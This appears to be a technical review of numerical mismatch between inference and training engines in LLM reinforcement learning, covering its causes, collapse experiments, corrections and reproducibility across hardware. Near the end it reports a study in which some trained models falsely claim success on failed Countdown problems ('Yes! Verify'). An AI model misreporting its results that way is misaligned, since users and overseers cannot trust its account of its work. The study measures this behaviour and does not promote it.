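*Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, August 2025) reported that vLLM and FSDP could assign very different probabilities to the same token under the same weights. For certain tokens, one engine returned a probability of 1 and the other 0. A nominally on-policy algorithm was therefore off-policy, even when it used each answer for only one update.

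Rounding wasn't the only suspected cause. The version of vLLM that Yao and colleagues examined adjusted the probabilities before drawing a token but couldn't directly return the adjusted values. A training engine that relied on the reported values would therefore use different probabilities from those used for sampling. They patched vLLM to return the adjusted probabilities.

A month later, *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) described four failed attempts to train Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems with tools. Each training step used 1,024 answers. After a period of stable learning, the updates suddenly became enormous and the model collapsed. The usual fixes didn't help. The runs that used each batch for a single update collapsed too, which led the researchers to suspect the software underneath the algorithm.

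These reports made the mismatch a plausible cause of collapse but didn't establish that it was the cause. A badly chosen learning rate or a faulty reward can also ruin a run, and collapse may itself increase the mismatch.

### Where the engines diverge

Rounding is much coarser in these models than in the robot policies of earlier sections. Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format with 8 binary digits of precision, compared with 24 in float32. Rounding a number once in BF16 can change it by up to about 0.4%, roughly 65,000 times the maximum change in float32.

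The engines also round at different points, just as processors with a combined multiply-and-add instruction round differently from those without one. A kernel that combines two operations can keep the intermediate result in float32, whereas separate kernels may round it to BF16 when storing it.

The two engines can use different kernels for the same operation. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) gives the example of PagedAttention and FlashAttention2, which both compute attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones, but add the same numbers in different orders. The paper also notes that inference engines often store intermediate results in 8 bits to save memory, while training keeps more precision.

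An inference engine's batch size changes constantly as new requests join the batch and finished ones leave. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2025) explains that a change in batch size can make the engine switch kernels, which can change the order in which it adds numbers. The same text can therefore receive slightly different probabilities depending on which other answers the engine is generating at the time.

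The parallel layout has a similar effect. When several GPUs share one matrix product, each computes a subtotal, so changing the number of GPUs changes the order of addition. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) compared the probabilities that Qwen3-8B produced under different configurations. On one set of competition problems, the largest gap averaged 0.0097. Removing the effect of batch size reduced this average only to 0.0084, because the results still depended on the number of GPUs.

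### Expert routing

Small rounding differences can have large effects in mixture-of-experts models. Each mixture-of-experts layer contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. If two experts are nearly tied for the last slot, rounding can change which one the router picks. The token then passes through different weights, so the layer's output may change by far more than the original rounding difference. Dense models use all their weights for every token, so rounding can't change which weights are used.

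Ma and colleagues measured how often two engines route tokens to different experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They used SGLang to generate answers to 2,048 mathematics problems, then ran the same text through Megatron. About 10% of routing decisions differed between the engines, and 94% of tokens went to different experts in at least one layer. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, was 0.0015 per token, compared with 0.00064 for the dense model Qwen3-8B. Tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the mixture-of-experts model as in the dense one.

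Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found an even sharper contrast between an older mixture-of-experts model, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, and a dense one. They compared the two engines' log probabilities for the most likely tokens at 6,000 positions. The difference exceeded 0.5 for 9.87% of tokens in the mixture-of-experts model and 0.003% in the dense one. The engines routed the current token to the same experts in all 24 layers at only 8% of positions. At those positions, 4.5% of the differences still exceeded 0.5, so different routing of the current token can't fully explain the mismatch.

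Differences on earlier tokens may account for much of the rest, since the model uses its results for those tokens when it calculates the next one. Ma and colleagues tested the combined effect by making Megatron use SGLang's choice of experts throughout each answer. The divergence fell to 0.00075, removing nearly nine-tenths of the excess over the dense model. Routing therefore seems to explain most of the additional mismatch in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but Yu and colleagues studied a different model and didn't repeat the test on it.

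### Training with and without the mismatch

Zhong and colleagues tested whether the mismatch alone can ruin training by building VeXact, an inference engine whose log probabilities are bitwise identical to FSDP's. VeXact shares FSDP's model code and kernels and adds numbers in an order that doesn't depend on the batch. They trained the same models with VeXact and with vLLM, keeping everything else the same.

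Their first experiments used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes one update per batch, which avoids the complications of reused answers and clipping. The larger experiment used 64 GPUs to train Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems, with answers of up to 20,480 tokens. Every 20 steps, the researchers tested the model on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students.

| | vLLM before the decline | vLLM after the decline | VeXact |
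|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.574 | 0.255 | 0.753 |
| AIME 2024 reward | 0.293 | 0.067 | 0.534 |

The vLLM run improved at first but began to deteriorate after step 280, while the VeXact run kept improving. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so small score differences mean little, but the final gap is equivalent to about 14 problems. A smaller dense model, Qwen3-1.7B, showed the same pattern, with unstable rewards and updates under vLLM and much steadier ones under VeXact.

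Both vLLM and the training software can run in compiled mode, which combines operations into fewer kernels, or in eager mode, which runs them separately. Ke and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with all four combinations. Training was stable when both engines used the same mode and collapsed when their modes differed. Since each mode worked well on either engine when the other matched it, the disagreement between the engines must have caused the collapse, and worse answers from vLLM are an unlikely explanation.

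In the same experiment, training stayed stable even though a small mismatch remained between the matched engines, so VeXact's success doesn't mean the mismatch has to be zero. Ke and colleagues suggest that errors in some parts of the network may disturb the updates more than errors elsewhere. If so, the average mismatch doesn't reliably predict whether a run will fail.

Other runs without a correction also had very different results. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with 8-bit inference and BF16 training, a combination chosen to make the mismatch large. Without a correction, training collapsed rapidly. By contrast, Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models without a correction, and all three improved slightly on average. Their training problems were at grade-school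 level, and in one sample the answers averaged only about 130 tokens. Differences accumulate less over such short answers, which may be why these runs did not collapse.

### Two sources for the old probability

GRPO divides each token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote it. Developers can get this old probability by recomputation, where the training engine calculates it again from the finished answer, or by bypass, where the inference engine passes on the value it recorded. Both methods give the same result if the engines agree exactly.

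Zhong and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen3-1.7B, with four updates per batch.

| Inference engine | Source of the old probability | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| VeXact | Same value from both engines | Stayed around 0.93 |
| vLLM | Recomputation | Fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, then dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665 |
| vLLM | Bypass | Fell to about 0.4 |

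They repeated the comparison with two other random seeds, a small Llama model and another set of problems. VeXact was more stable each time.

Recomputation fails because the mismatch disappears from the ratio without disappearing from the data. Suppose the inference engine chose a token with probability 0.40 and the training engine assigns it 0.50. Before the first update, the recomputed ratio is 0.50 / 0.50 = 1, as if the training engine's own policy had written the answer. Clipping then limits how far the weights move from that starting point but can't detect that the starting point was wrong. Zheng and colleagues make the problem visible by splitting the full ratio into two factors:

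current training probability / old inference probability = (old training / old inference) × (current training / old training)

In the example, the first factor is 1.25. Recomputation leaves it out and keeps only the second.

The omission has a systematic effect. Zhong and colleagues calculated each token's contribution to the update with each of the two denominators. Using the training engine's value shifted the contributions in a way that depended on the sign of the advantage, and the shift was larger for tokens from below-average answers. A consistent shift accumulates over many updates, whereas random noise would tend to cancel.

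Common warning signs may not reveal this problem. During the first 700 steps with recomputation, the estimated distance between the old and new policies stayed close to that of the VeXact run, although the reward was already falling. That estimate uses the training engine's probabilities for both policies, so it doesn't measure how much those probabilities differ from vLLM's.

Bypass restores the missing factor. In the example, its ratio starts at 0.50 / 0.40 = 1.25, which correctly compares the training engine's policy with the policy that generated the answer. But if the clipping limit is 1.2, the ratio already exceeds it, so a token with a positive advantage adds nothing to the update even though the weights haven't changed yet.

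Zhong and colleagues identify a deeper problem with bypass. The training engine computes a weight update to move its own probabilities in the right direction. The inference engine calculates probabilities differently, so the same update may not have the intended effect there.

### Updates that move the wrong way

To test this explanation, Zhong and colleagues looked at the first ten steps of training Qwen3-1.7B on grade-school mathematics problems. After each update, they recalculated the log probabilities of the tokens in earlier answers. The update should have made tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. With vLLM, the probabilities of 17.3% of the tokens moved in the wrong direction, compared with none with VeXact.

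For example, suppose an update raises a token's log probability in the training engine from −1.000 to −0.999. If δ rises from 0.002 to 0.005, the token's log probability in the inference engine falls from −1.002 to −1.004. The inference engine will then sample the token less often when it generates the next batch, even though the update made the token more likely in the training engine.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that the size of the mismatch is closely tied to the model's current weights, so it can change during training. This disputes the common view that the mismatch is fixed background noise. Some of the progress made in the training engine can therefore come from exploiting that engine's particular rounding errors, and this part is lost when the inference engine loads the new weights. The loss also affects users, who receive their answers from an inference engine. *Reformulate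 LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy* (2026) argues that the purpose of training is to improve the policy running in the inference engine rather than the one in the training engine.

The 17.3% figure includes every movement in the wrong direction regardless of size, and many of them may have been tiny. It also covers only ten steps, long before the collapses in the other experiments, so it supports the explanation but doesn't prove that these movements caused the collapses.

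The zero for VeXact is surprising as well. A correct and an incorrect answer to the same problem often begin with the same word, which then has a positive advantage in one answer and a negative advantage in the other. Its probability can't rise and fall at the same time, so at least one of the two occurrences should count as a wrong movement, even with perfectly matched engines. The paper's short description of the test doesn't cover such cases. The contrast between the engines is still informative, but the exact percentages may depend on the counting method.

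### Mathematics problems and open models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. Zhong and colleagues plan to extend their tests to tasks such as programming. Liu and colleagues' failed runs involved tools and several rounds of interaction but had no matched comparison like VeXact.

The studies also tested a narrow range of models. Zhong and colleagues used two Qwen models and a small Llama model, and Ke and colleagues used only models with Qwen's architecture. The largest model in either study has 30 billion parameters. Companies that train larger, closed models may use engines that match better or worse than vLLM and FSDP do. It is therefore unknown how much the mismatch affects their training, and the effect may change whenever they replace a kernel or rearrange their GPUs.

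## Corrections and exact matching for language-model training

Developers can deal with the mismatch between the two engines by correcting the weight updates for it, or by changing the engines so that they disagree less or not at all. Corrections usually add little computation, but the model still learns under one set of probabilities and answers users under another. Exact agreement avoids this until someone runs the model with other software, but it slows generation.

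### Weighting tokens

The usual correction is importance sampling, a statistical method for estimating an average under one set of probabilities from samples drawn under another. It multiplies each token's contribution to the update by a weight:

weight = probability in the training engine / probability in the inference engine

A token that the inference engine chooses twice as often as it should gets a weight of 0.5, which cancels the excess.

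Large weights cause trouble. A token with probability 0.001 in the inference engine and 0.02 in the training engine gets a weight of 20, so it can dominate the update on the rare occasions when it appears. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed truncated importance sampling, which limits the weight to a maximum C:

weight = min(training probability / inference probability, C)

With C = 2, the weight of 20 becomes 2 and the weight of 0.5 stays the same. This limit makes the updates vary less but leaves the most mismatched tokens undercorrected. GRPO with recomputation leaves out the ratio between the engines' token probabilities, and the weight also restores that ratio up to the limit.

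Token weights still don't correct for differences in the preceding text, so Liu and colleagues proposed a single weight for the whole answer, the product of all its token ratios. This is correct in principle, but the products become extreme. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model whose typical answer was 39 times less probable in the training engine, the typical weight would be about 0.03. The weights must average 1, so a few answers would have very large weights. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe training with this version as more stable but slow.

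The main overhead is an extra forward pass through the training engine to calculate the old probabilities. Qi and colleagues assume that a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, which makes the extra pass a quarter of the total training computation. Algorithms that make one update per batch don't need it, because the update already calculates those probabilities.

### Rejecting tokens and answers

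Developers can limit an extreme weight (truncation) or set it to zero (rejection). *Rollout Correction* (Li, 2025) documents both options for verl, an open-source training library. The default limit for truncation is 2, with typical values of 1.5 to 5 for tokens and 2 to 10 for whole answers. The IcePop method drops tokens whose ratio falls outside a range, such as 0.5 to 5. Li recommends truncation when the mismatch is moderate, because every answer still contributes. He recommends rejection when the mismatch is severe or the answers with the largest weights are probably garbage.

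In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, Zhong and colleagues tested these corrections against a run without mismatch, which used their exactly matched inference engine, VeXact. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with vLLM and discarded answers whose tokens had too high a mismatch score. One such score is r − 1 − log r, where r is the ratio between the two engines' probabilities. It is zero when the engines agree and 0.027 when r is 1.25.

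Measuring the mismatch between the engines worked better than measuring the ratio that PPO clips, which also changes as the policy learns. Rejecting answers and truncating token weights at 2 together came closest to VeXact's reward curve. Zhong and colleagues suggest the two filters catch different problems, since some answers contain one badly mismatched token and others accumulate many small differences.

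The test covers one small model and uses thresholds from earlier work. Without an exact reference, developers can see whether the reward looks normal but not how close a correction comes to mismatch-free training. Rejection also discards answers that took time to generate, some of which may have been useful.

### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, trace the instability to a small push that repeats at every update. Suppose a model can choose only token A or token B, and every choice earns a reward of 1. There is nothing to learn, so the updates should cancel on average. The training engine gives each token a probability of 0.5. In suitable units, an update raises A by 0.5 when the model chose A and lowers it by 0.5 when the model chose B. If the inference engine chooses A with probability 0.6, the average change is

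0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1

The training engine therefore moves toward A only because the inference engine picks A more often. After the update, the inference engine loads the new weights. If it still picks A more often by a similar margin, the training engine keeps moving toward A. Marek and Ryabinin call this drift. A model that imitates a fixed teacher eventually settles, but here the teacher is the inference engine, which changes with every update.

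GRPO's advantages average zero over a group of answers, but the drift remains. After a promising start to an answer, the expected advantage is positive, so the training engine's token probabilities still move toward the inference engine's at that point.

Score centering subtracts the average push, calculated with the inference engine's probabilities. In the example, choosing A now pushes A up by 0.4 and choosing B pushes A down by 0.6, so the average push is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. The correction doesn't divide one probability by another, so rare tokens can't produce huge weights.

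An exact calculation needs the inference engine's probability for every token in the vocabulary. For 1,024 answers of 32,000 tokens, these probabilities would take up about 20 terabytes. The researchers instead stored the 128 most likely tokens at each position and estimated the rest from the training engine. Their training times were within 1% of those for runs with other corrections. They used their own inference software and didn't measure the overhead in vLLM or SGLang.

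They tested the method by generating answers at lower and lower numerical precision while keeping the training engine in BF16. The table gives the training accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics problems. FP8 and FP4 are 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats, INT8 and INT4 are the corresponding integer formats, and the cache holds intermediate results that the inference engine reuses.

| Inference engine | No correction | Truncated importance sampling | Score centering |
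|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 58% | Similar | Similar |
| FP8 with FP4 cache | Collapsed within 200 steps | 51% | 52% |
| INT8 with INT4 cache | Below 5% | 12% | 30% |

Score centering has a clear advantage only in the last row, where the mismatch is deliberately severe. Marek and Ryabinin argue that this setting stands in for a longer run with a milder mismatch, in which drift has more time to accumulate. That is plausible, but they didn't have the budget to test it.

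Developers use low-precision rollouts because generating answers is the slow part of training. Marek and Ryabinin cite conflicting reports on whether training stays stable with them. Qiu and colleagues found that FP8 rollouts were stable with token weights alone. Microsoft's runs for its model MAI-Thinking-1 diverged even though the team used BF16 rollouts and tried to reduce the mismatch. Slow drift could explain both results if Microsoft's runs were long enough.

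Score centering is a less complete correction when the inference engine uses old model weights. In a test that updated the engine only every 64 steps, score centering worked best when combined with token weights.

### Lowering the learning rate

Another remedy is to make each update smaller by lowering the learning rate. In *Beyond Precision*, training of Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed at around step 300, just as the mismatch rose sharply. The researchers tried several forms of importance sampling, and only token truncation prevented the collapse. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth of its original value also kept the mismatch low, but it slowed the early, healthy part of training.

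They therefore kept the full learning rate at first, then halved it at regular intervals until it reached a tenth of its original value. In theory, an update's progress is roughly proportional to the learning rate, while the damage from noise grows with the square of the rate, so halving the rate halves the progress but cuts the damage to a quarter.

The best interval for halving the rate depends on when the answers lengthen. Around step 110, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to more than 3,000 within a few steps. Halving the rate every 125 or 204 steps kept training stable, while an interval of 250 only delayed the collapse. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the answers lengthened at about step 90, and an interval of 160 worked best. The researchers therefore recommend an interval of 1.8 times the step at which the answers lengthen.

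The schedule needs no extra computation, and early decay did little harm in these runs. But the factor of 1.8 comes from two related models and one set of mathematics problems, so it may not hold elsewhere.

### FP16 instead of BF16

Qi and colleagues propose reducing the mismatch by changing the number format in both engines. FP16 and BF16 each use one of their 16 bits for the sign, but they divide the other 15 differently between the exponent, which sets the range, and the fraction, which sets the precision.

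| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Next number above 1 | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 1.00098 | About 66,000 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 1.0078 | About 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

FP16 is eight times finer than BF16. It stores 1.003 as about 1.0029, while BF16 rounds it to 1. Two engines that round at different points therefore produce results that are closer together in FP16.

The drawback of FP16 is its narrow range. Training calculates a gradient for every weight, which determines how the weight should change, and many gradients are tiny. FP16 would round a gradient of 10⁻⁸ to zero. Loss scaling prevents this by multiplying the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, by a large factor, which scales every gradient by the same amount. With a factor of 65,536, the gradient becomes about 0.00066, which FP16 can store. The program divides the gradients by the same factor before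 it changes the weights, and it lowers the factor if a number overflows. Common frameworks include loss scaling, so switching to FP16 takes a few lines of code, although large runs have to check for overflow across all their GPUs before each update.

Qi and colleagues report higher and more stable rewards with FP16 across several algorithms, three model families and two training frameworks, including runs with a 14-billion-parameter dense model and a mixture-of-experts model. Later results show less benefit from FP16. An FP16 run in *Beyond Precision* collapsed much as the BF16 run had, and the learning-rate schedule stabilized it. Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models, and FP16 raised their average scores by only 0.03 to 0.27 points over BF16 without a correction. However, those BF16 runs were already fairly stable, so there was no collapse for FP16 to prevent.

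### Replaying the choice of experts

Ma and colleagues turned their test with shared expert choices into routing replay, a training method for mixture-of-experts models. The training engine reuses the inference engine's expert choices but still calculates the weight given to each expert's output, so the router can continue to learn.

Two sets of runs trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems for up to 180 steps, with one update per batch. One set started from the base model and the other from a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. The score is the best average on four mathematics benchmarks.

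| Starting model | Correction | Best score | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | None | 62.2 | Step 60 |
| Fine-tuned | Token truncation | 66.2 | Step 105 |
| Fine-tuned | Routing replay | 71.8 | None |
| Fine-tuned | Both | 70.1 | None |
| Base | None | 61.7 | Step 105 |
| Base | Token truncation | 69.2 | None |
| Base | Routing replay | 70.7 | None |
| Base | Both | 69.2 | None |

Each score is the peak of a single run, so differences of one or two points mean little. The collapses are stronger evidence. By the time the uncorrected fine-tuned model collapsed, the engines' probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for over 10% of tokens. With replay, that share stayed below 0.01%.

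Replay also worked outside mathematics, on software engineering tasks with several rounds of tool use. Training without replay collapsed after about 90 steps, with a score of 31.8% on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Training with replay stayed stable and reached 38.6%.

Replay slowed training by about 3%. Storing the choices took up to 2.5 gigabytes of ordinary memory per machine, and GPU memory only while a sequence was in use. Replay can't help dense models, and it doesn't remove ordinary rounding differences.

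### Kernels that produce the same bits

A batch-invariant kernel adds the terms of each sum in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. When the batch is small, an ordinary kernel may split a sum among several processor cores. A batch-invariant kernel keeps the order fixed by giving the whole sum to one core, which leaves some cores idle.

This makes an engine consistent with itself, but two engines must also use the same kernels to match each other. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how the developers of vLLM and the training engine TorchTitan did this in November 2025. They checked every kernel call used to calculate token probabilities, used vLLM's kernels in both engines, and wrote the extra code that training needs to calculate weight changes. In a 100-step run with Qwen3 1.7B on grade-school math problems, the engines' probabilities matched bit for bit. The model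 learned faster and reached a higher reward than with mismatched kernels.

The matched run was 2.4 times slower. This first version didn't use compilation, and the developers planned to tune the kernels. They also had to maintain a separate copy of the model's code in each engine, so a small edit to one could break the match.

Batch-invariant kernels don't produce matching results if the engines divide a sum among different numbers of GPUs. One GPU might add four subtotals as ((a + b) + c) + d, while two GPUs add them as (a + b) + (c + d). *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* describes kernels that always add in pairs, as in the second expression, whether the subtotals are on one GPU or several.

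The researchers gave Qwen3-8B the same competition problems with the same random seed under 12 combinations of batch size and GPU count. Ordinary kernels produced 12 different answers per problem, batch-invariant kernels about 8, and the new kernels one. In reinforcement learning with Qwen3-1.7B on grade-school problems, the share of problems solved on the first attempt reached 0.60 with ordinary kernels, 0.68 with batch-invariant ones and 0.73 with the new ones.

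On four GPUs, the new kernels increased Qwen3-8B's response time by 22% to 63%. Batch invariance accounted for 10% to 33% and the fixed pairing for another 5% to 30%. This is much less than the earlier 2.4-fold slowdown, but that figure covers the whole training run rather than generation alone. Zhong and colleagues describe VeXact's speed as reasonable but do not compare it with vLLM's.

### The tokens with the largest mismatch

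Yu and colleagues argue that a fixed limit on token weights targets the wrong tokens. They measure the disagreement between the engines in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the token's probability. For a difference ε in log-odds,

training probability / inference probability = p + (1 − p) × e^ε

where p is the probability in the training engine. A difference of 1 gives a ratio of 1.86 for a token with p = 0.5 but only 1.017 for one with p = 0.99. In their measurements, ε was about equally spread for confident and uncertain tokens. A fixed limit of 2 therefore acts mostly on uncertain tokens and overlooks large disagreements about confident ones.

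They replace it with a limit that tightens as the model becomes more confident:

limit = 1 + 2.3 × (1 − p)

The limit is 3.07 at p = 0.1, 2.15 at p = 0.5 and 1.023 at p = 0.99. A minimum margin keeps the limit from cutting off rounding errors for the most confident tokens. The calculation needs no extra pass through the model.

The table gives the average score on five mathematics benchmarks, over three training runs per method.

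| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 30.99 | 35.83 | 68.26 |
| Token truncation | 31.40 | 36.02 | 69.14 |
| Whole-answer truncation | 32.28 | 35.95 | 68.99 |
| IcePop | 34.18 | 36.73 | 68.99 |
| FP16 | 31.02 | 36.07 | 68.53 |
| Confidence-dependent limit | 34.78 | 37.16 | 69.88 |

The new method has the highest average score on all three models, but it leads IcePop by less than a point, which is close to the variation between runs. An additional test on the smallest model gives stronger evidence for the method. A fixed limit of 1.13 cut the weights of about as many tokens (4.3%, compared with 3.8% for the new method), but the average score fell to 8.88, so the choice of tokens mattered more than their number.

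### Precision, optimization or a few tokens

The studies disagree about the underlying problem. Qi and colleagues blame the low precision of BF16. *Beyond Precision* reports an FP16 run that collapsed, so more precise 16-bit numbers are not always enough. Rounding could still be the cause, because FP16 reduces the mismatch without removing it.

*Beyond Precision* presents the mismatch as an optimization problem instead. In its learning-rate experiments, smaller updates kept the mismatch low with the same engines and number format, so it isn't fixed background noise. But smaller updates would also slow the drift that Marek and Ryabinin describe, so the success of the learning-rate schedule doesn't show that the mismatch is harmless. The stable VeXact runs rule out poor training settings as the sole cause of the vLLM failures.

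A direct test would repeat the Qwen3-4B-Base run at its original learning rate with exactly matched engines. If the run still collapsed around step 300, the mismatch could not be the cause.

Yu and colleagues attribute the problem to a small share of tokens, especially those where the engines choose different experts. Their test with the limit of 1.13 shows that truncations of similar extent don't all work equally well. But expert routing can't be the whole explanation, because dense models collapse too. Zhong and colleagues found that the average mismatch in the dense Qwen3-1.7B was small, but that the probabilities of occasional tokens differed by a factor of almost 2.7. The uncorrected runs of Yu and colleagues didn't collapse, so their scores are better evidence of how well a model learns than of why training fails.

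These explanations are largely compatible. The number format affects the size of the mismatch, expert routing makes it much larger for some tokens, and the learning rate affects how quickly the effects of the mismatch build up.

### What large developers use

Large developers have published several solutions. According to Yu and colleagues, the Ling Team, which trains models with about a trillion parameters, used IcePop in 2025 and later KPop. KPop drops a token when the KL divergence between the two engines' probabilities for it is too large, a test that takes the model's confidence into account. Zhong and colleagues report that DeepSeek developed faster batch-invariant kernels for DeepSeek-V4. MiniMax ran the output layer of its M1 model in float32, but Qi and colleagues note that this didn't prevent collapse in other groups' tests. Researchers at Xiaomi and Peking University developed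 routing replay.

### Serving the finished model

A finished model may run on different GPUs, with different software or in a lower precision. The corrections don't prepare it for this, because they adjust the updates to suit the training engine's probabilities. Qi and colleagues call the resulting loss in performance the deployment gap. Exact matching closes this gap only for the setup developers matched, because a different type of GPU may still round differently.

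Measurements on finished models show modest changes in scores. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, changing only the number of GPUs moved Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 by more than 4%, or slightly more than one of the 30 problems. The paper also cites an earlier study by Yuan and colleagues in which setup changes moved AIME accuracy by up to 9%.

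Qi and colleagues compared number formats with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek had trained with reinforcement learning. With up to 32,000 tokens per answer, the small model scored 29.9 on AIME 2024 in BF16, 30.9 in FP16 and 28.4 in float32. With up to 8,000 tokens, it scored 22.6, 20.1 and 22.3, respectively. No format was consistently better, and with 32 answers to each problem, chance could explain most of these differences.

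These tests don't show whether reinforcement learning makes a model more sensitive to such changes, because they don't compare a model before and after that training. They also don't cover 8-bit or 4-bit serving, where rounding is much coarser. To measure the effect of coarser rounding, researchers could train one model with matched engines and another with mismatched ones, then score both in BF16 and in 8 bits.

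Developers who know they will serve a model in 8 bits can prepare for it during training. Marek and Ryabinin recommend using the same quantization in both engines, which would also train the model in the format its users will receive.

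## Repeating the training on other hardware or with another library

A developer who doesn't have a policy's weights, or who wants to check a published result, has to train the policy again. Small numerical differences then have much longer to grow than in a single rollout, because each update changes the policy that collects the data for the next update. The new policy can get the same score as the old one and still behave differently.

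In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, six times with the same data, seed and objective, changing only how the GPU divided up the work. The six models solved between 33% and 46% of the test problems. When they failed, one model's output acknowledged the failure 19% of the time and another's 85%.

### Six ways to calculate the same update

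In the task, called Countdown, the model has to write an arithmetic expression that uses each of four given numbers once and equals a given target. Feng and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 865 correct solutions and 135 examples that ended by reporting a failure. They then trained it for 300 steps with a variant of GRPO, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct.

Each training step used 32 answers. A GPU without enough memory for all 32 can process them in smaller groups and add up the gradients before changing the weights. The group size would not affect the result in exact arithmetic, but on a GPU it changes which kernels run and the order of addition.

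| Answers per group | Groups per update | Failures admitted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 0.186 | 0.463 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.519 | 0.354 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.836 | 0.435 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.787 | 0.412 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.848 | 0.365 |
| 32 | 1 | 0.644 | 0.327 |

The rates come from each model's 480 answers to 20 problems that the starting model had failed. With around 300 failures per model, random variation in the test alone would typically shift the admission rate by only about 0.03.

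As a control, the researchers repeated one configuration five times on two machines with the same type of GPU. The results were bitwise identical every time, which ruled out hidden randomness. Changing the group size did not change the first batch of answers, but the first update produced slightly different weights, and the models gradually began to write different answers and learn from them. Switching from a B200 GPU to an H200 changed the answers from the first step. The final admission rate was 0.787 on the B200 and 0.204 on the H200, but the solve rates were similar.

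A developer who kept the model with the best score would have chosen the one that admitted failure least often. That was a coincidence, since the score and the rate of admitting failure were almost uncorrelated across 20 further runs with different seeds.

### Why the score can stay steady while behaviour changes

Every run is rewarded for correct answers, so training pushes all of them toward similar solve rates. It doesn't push them toward writing similar text after failing. In the study, one failed answer ended with "No exact solution turned up in this search." In another, the model claimed success with "Yes! Verify" and then gave an expression equal to 15 instead of the target, 10. Both answers earn zero reward, and an accuracy test counts both as wrong.

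Feng and colleagues tested this explanation with a phrase unrelated to failure, "Thanks for the question." When the fine-tuning examples contained the phrase but gave no rule for using it, its frequency after reinforcement learning ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. They then added a marker to each problem and fine-tuned the model to use the phrase after one marker but not the other. At the end, 19 of 20 runs still followed this rule perfectly. The variation therefore depended on how firmly training had specified the behaviour, not on the behaviour's connection to failure.

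Runs can also diverge later in training. In the most extreme of several tests, the researchers saved a run at step 150 and continued it ten times, changing only the random choice of tokens. The ten final models reported between 11% and 88% of their failures.

The runs became more alike when the researchers added a penalty for moving away from the starting model's probabilities on wrong answers. Across 20 Countdown runs, the standard deviation of the admission rate fell from 0.189 to 0.089, although slower learning explains part of this. On a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid, the penalty lowered the solve rate by about 0.08. With a 7-billion-parameter model, however, the solve rate rose by 0.07.

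### Other models and tasks

The table gives the lowest and highest rates among repeated runs with different seeds.

| Model and task | Runs | Failures admitted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 0.257–0.903 | 0.340–0.490 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 0.000–0.986 | 0.460–0.610 |
| OLMo-2-1B, Countdown | 20 | 0.072–0.903 | 0.375–0.492 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 19 | 0.000–0.770 | 0.150–0.561 |
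| Qwen2.5-32B, Countdown | 8 | 0.056–0.628 | 0.302–0.619 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown, PPO | 8 | 0.673–0.814 | 0.227–0.263 |

The two largest models are weaker evidence for a steady score, because their solve rates also varied widely. The 32-billion-parameter model was instructed to report failures rather than fine-tuned on failure reports, so the fine-tuning can't be the only cause of the spread.

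Some models were more consistent. A version of Qwen trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 varied by only 0.076, and Phi-4 admitted failure at a uniformly high rate, though its solve rate varied. Each of these tests had only three runs. Feng and colleagues also point out that their tasks are artificial, so the study doesn't establish how common the problem is in models that people use.

Scores can vary more between training runs than behavior does. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), accuracy varied by 7.7 percentage points across three seeds, but the models reasoned in Greek, as intended, every time.

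### Same code and seeds, different processors

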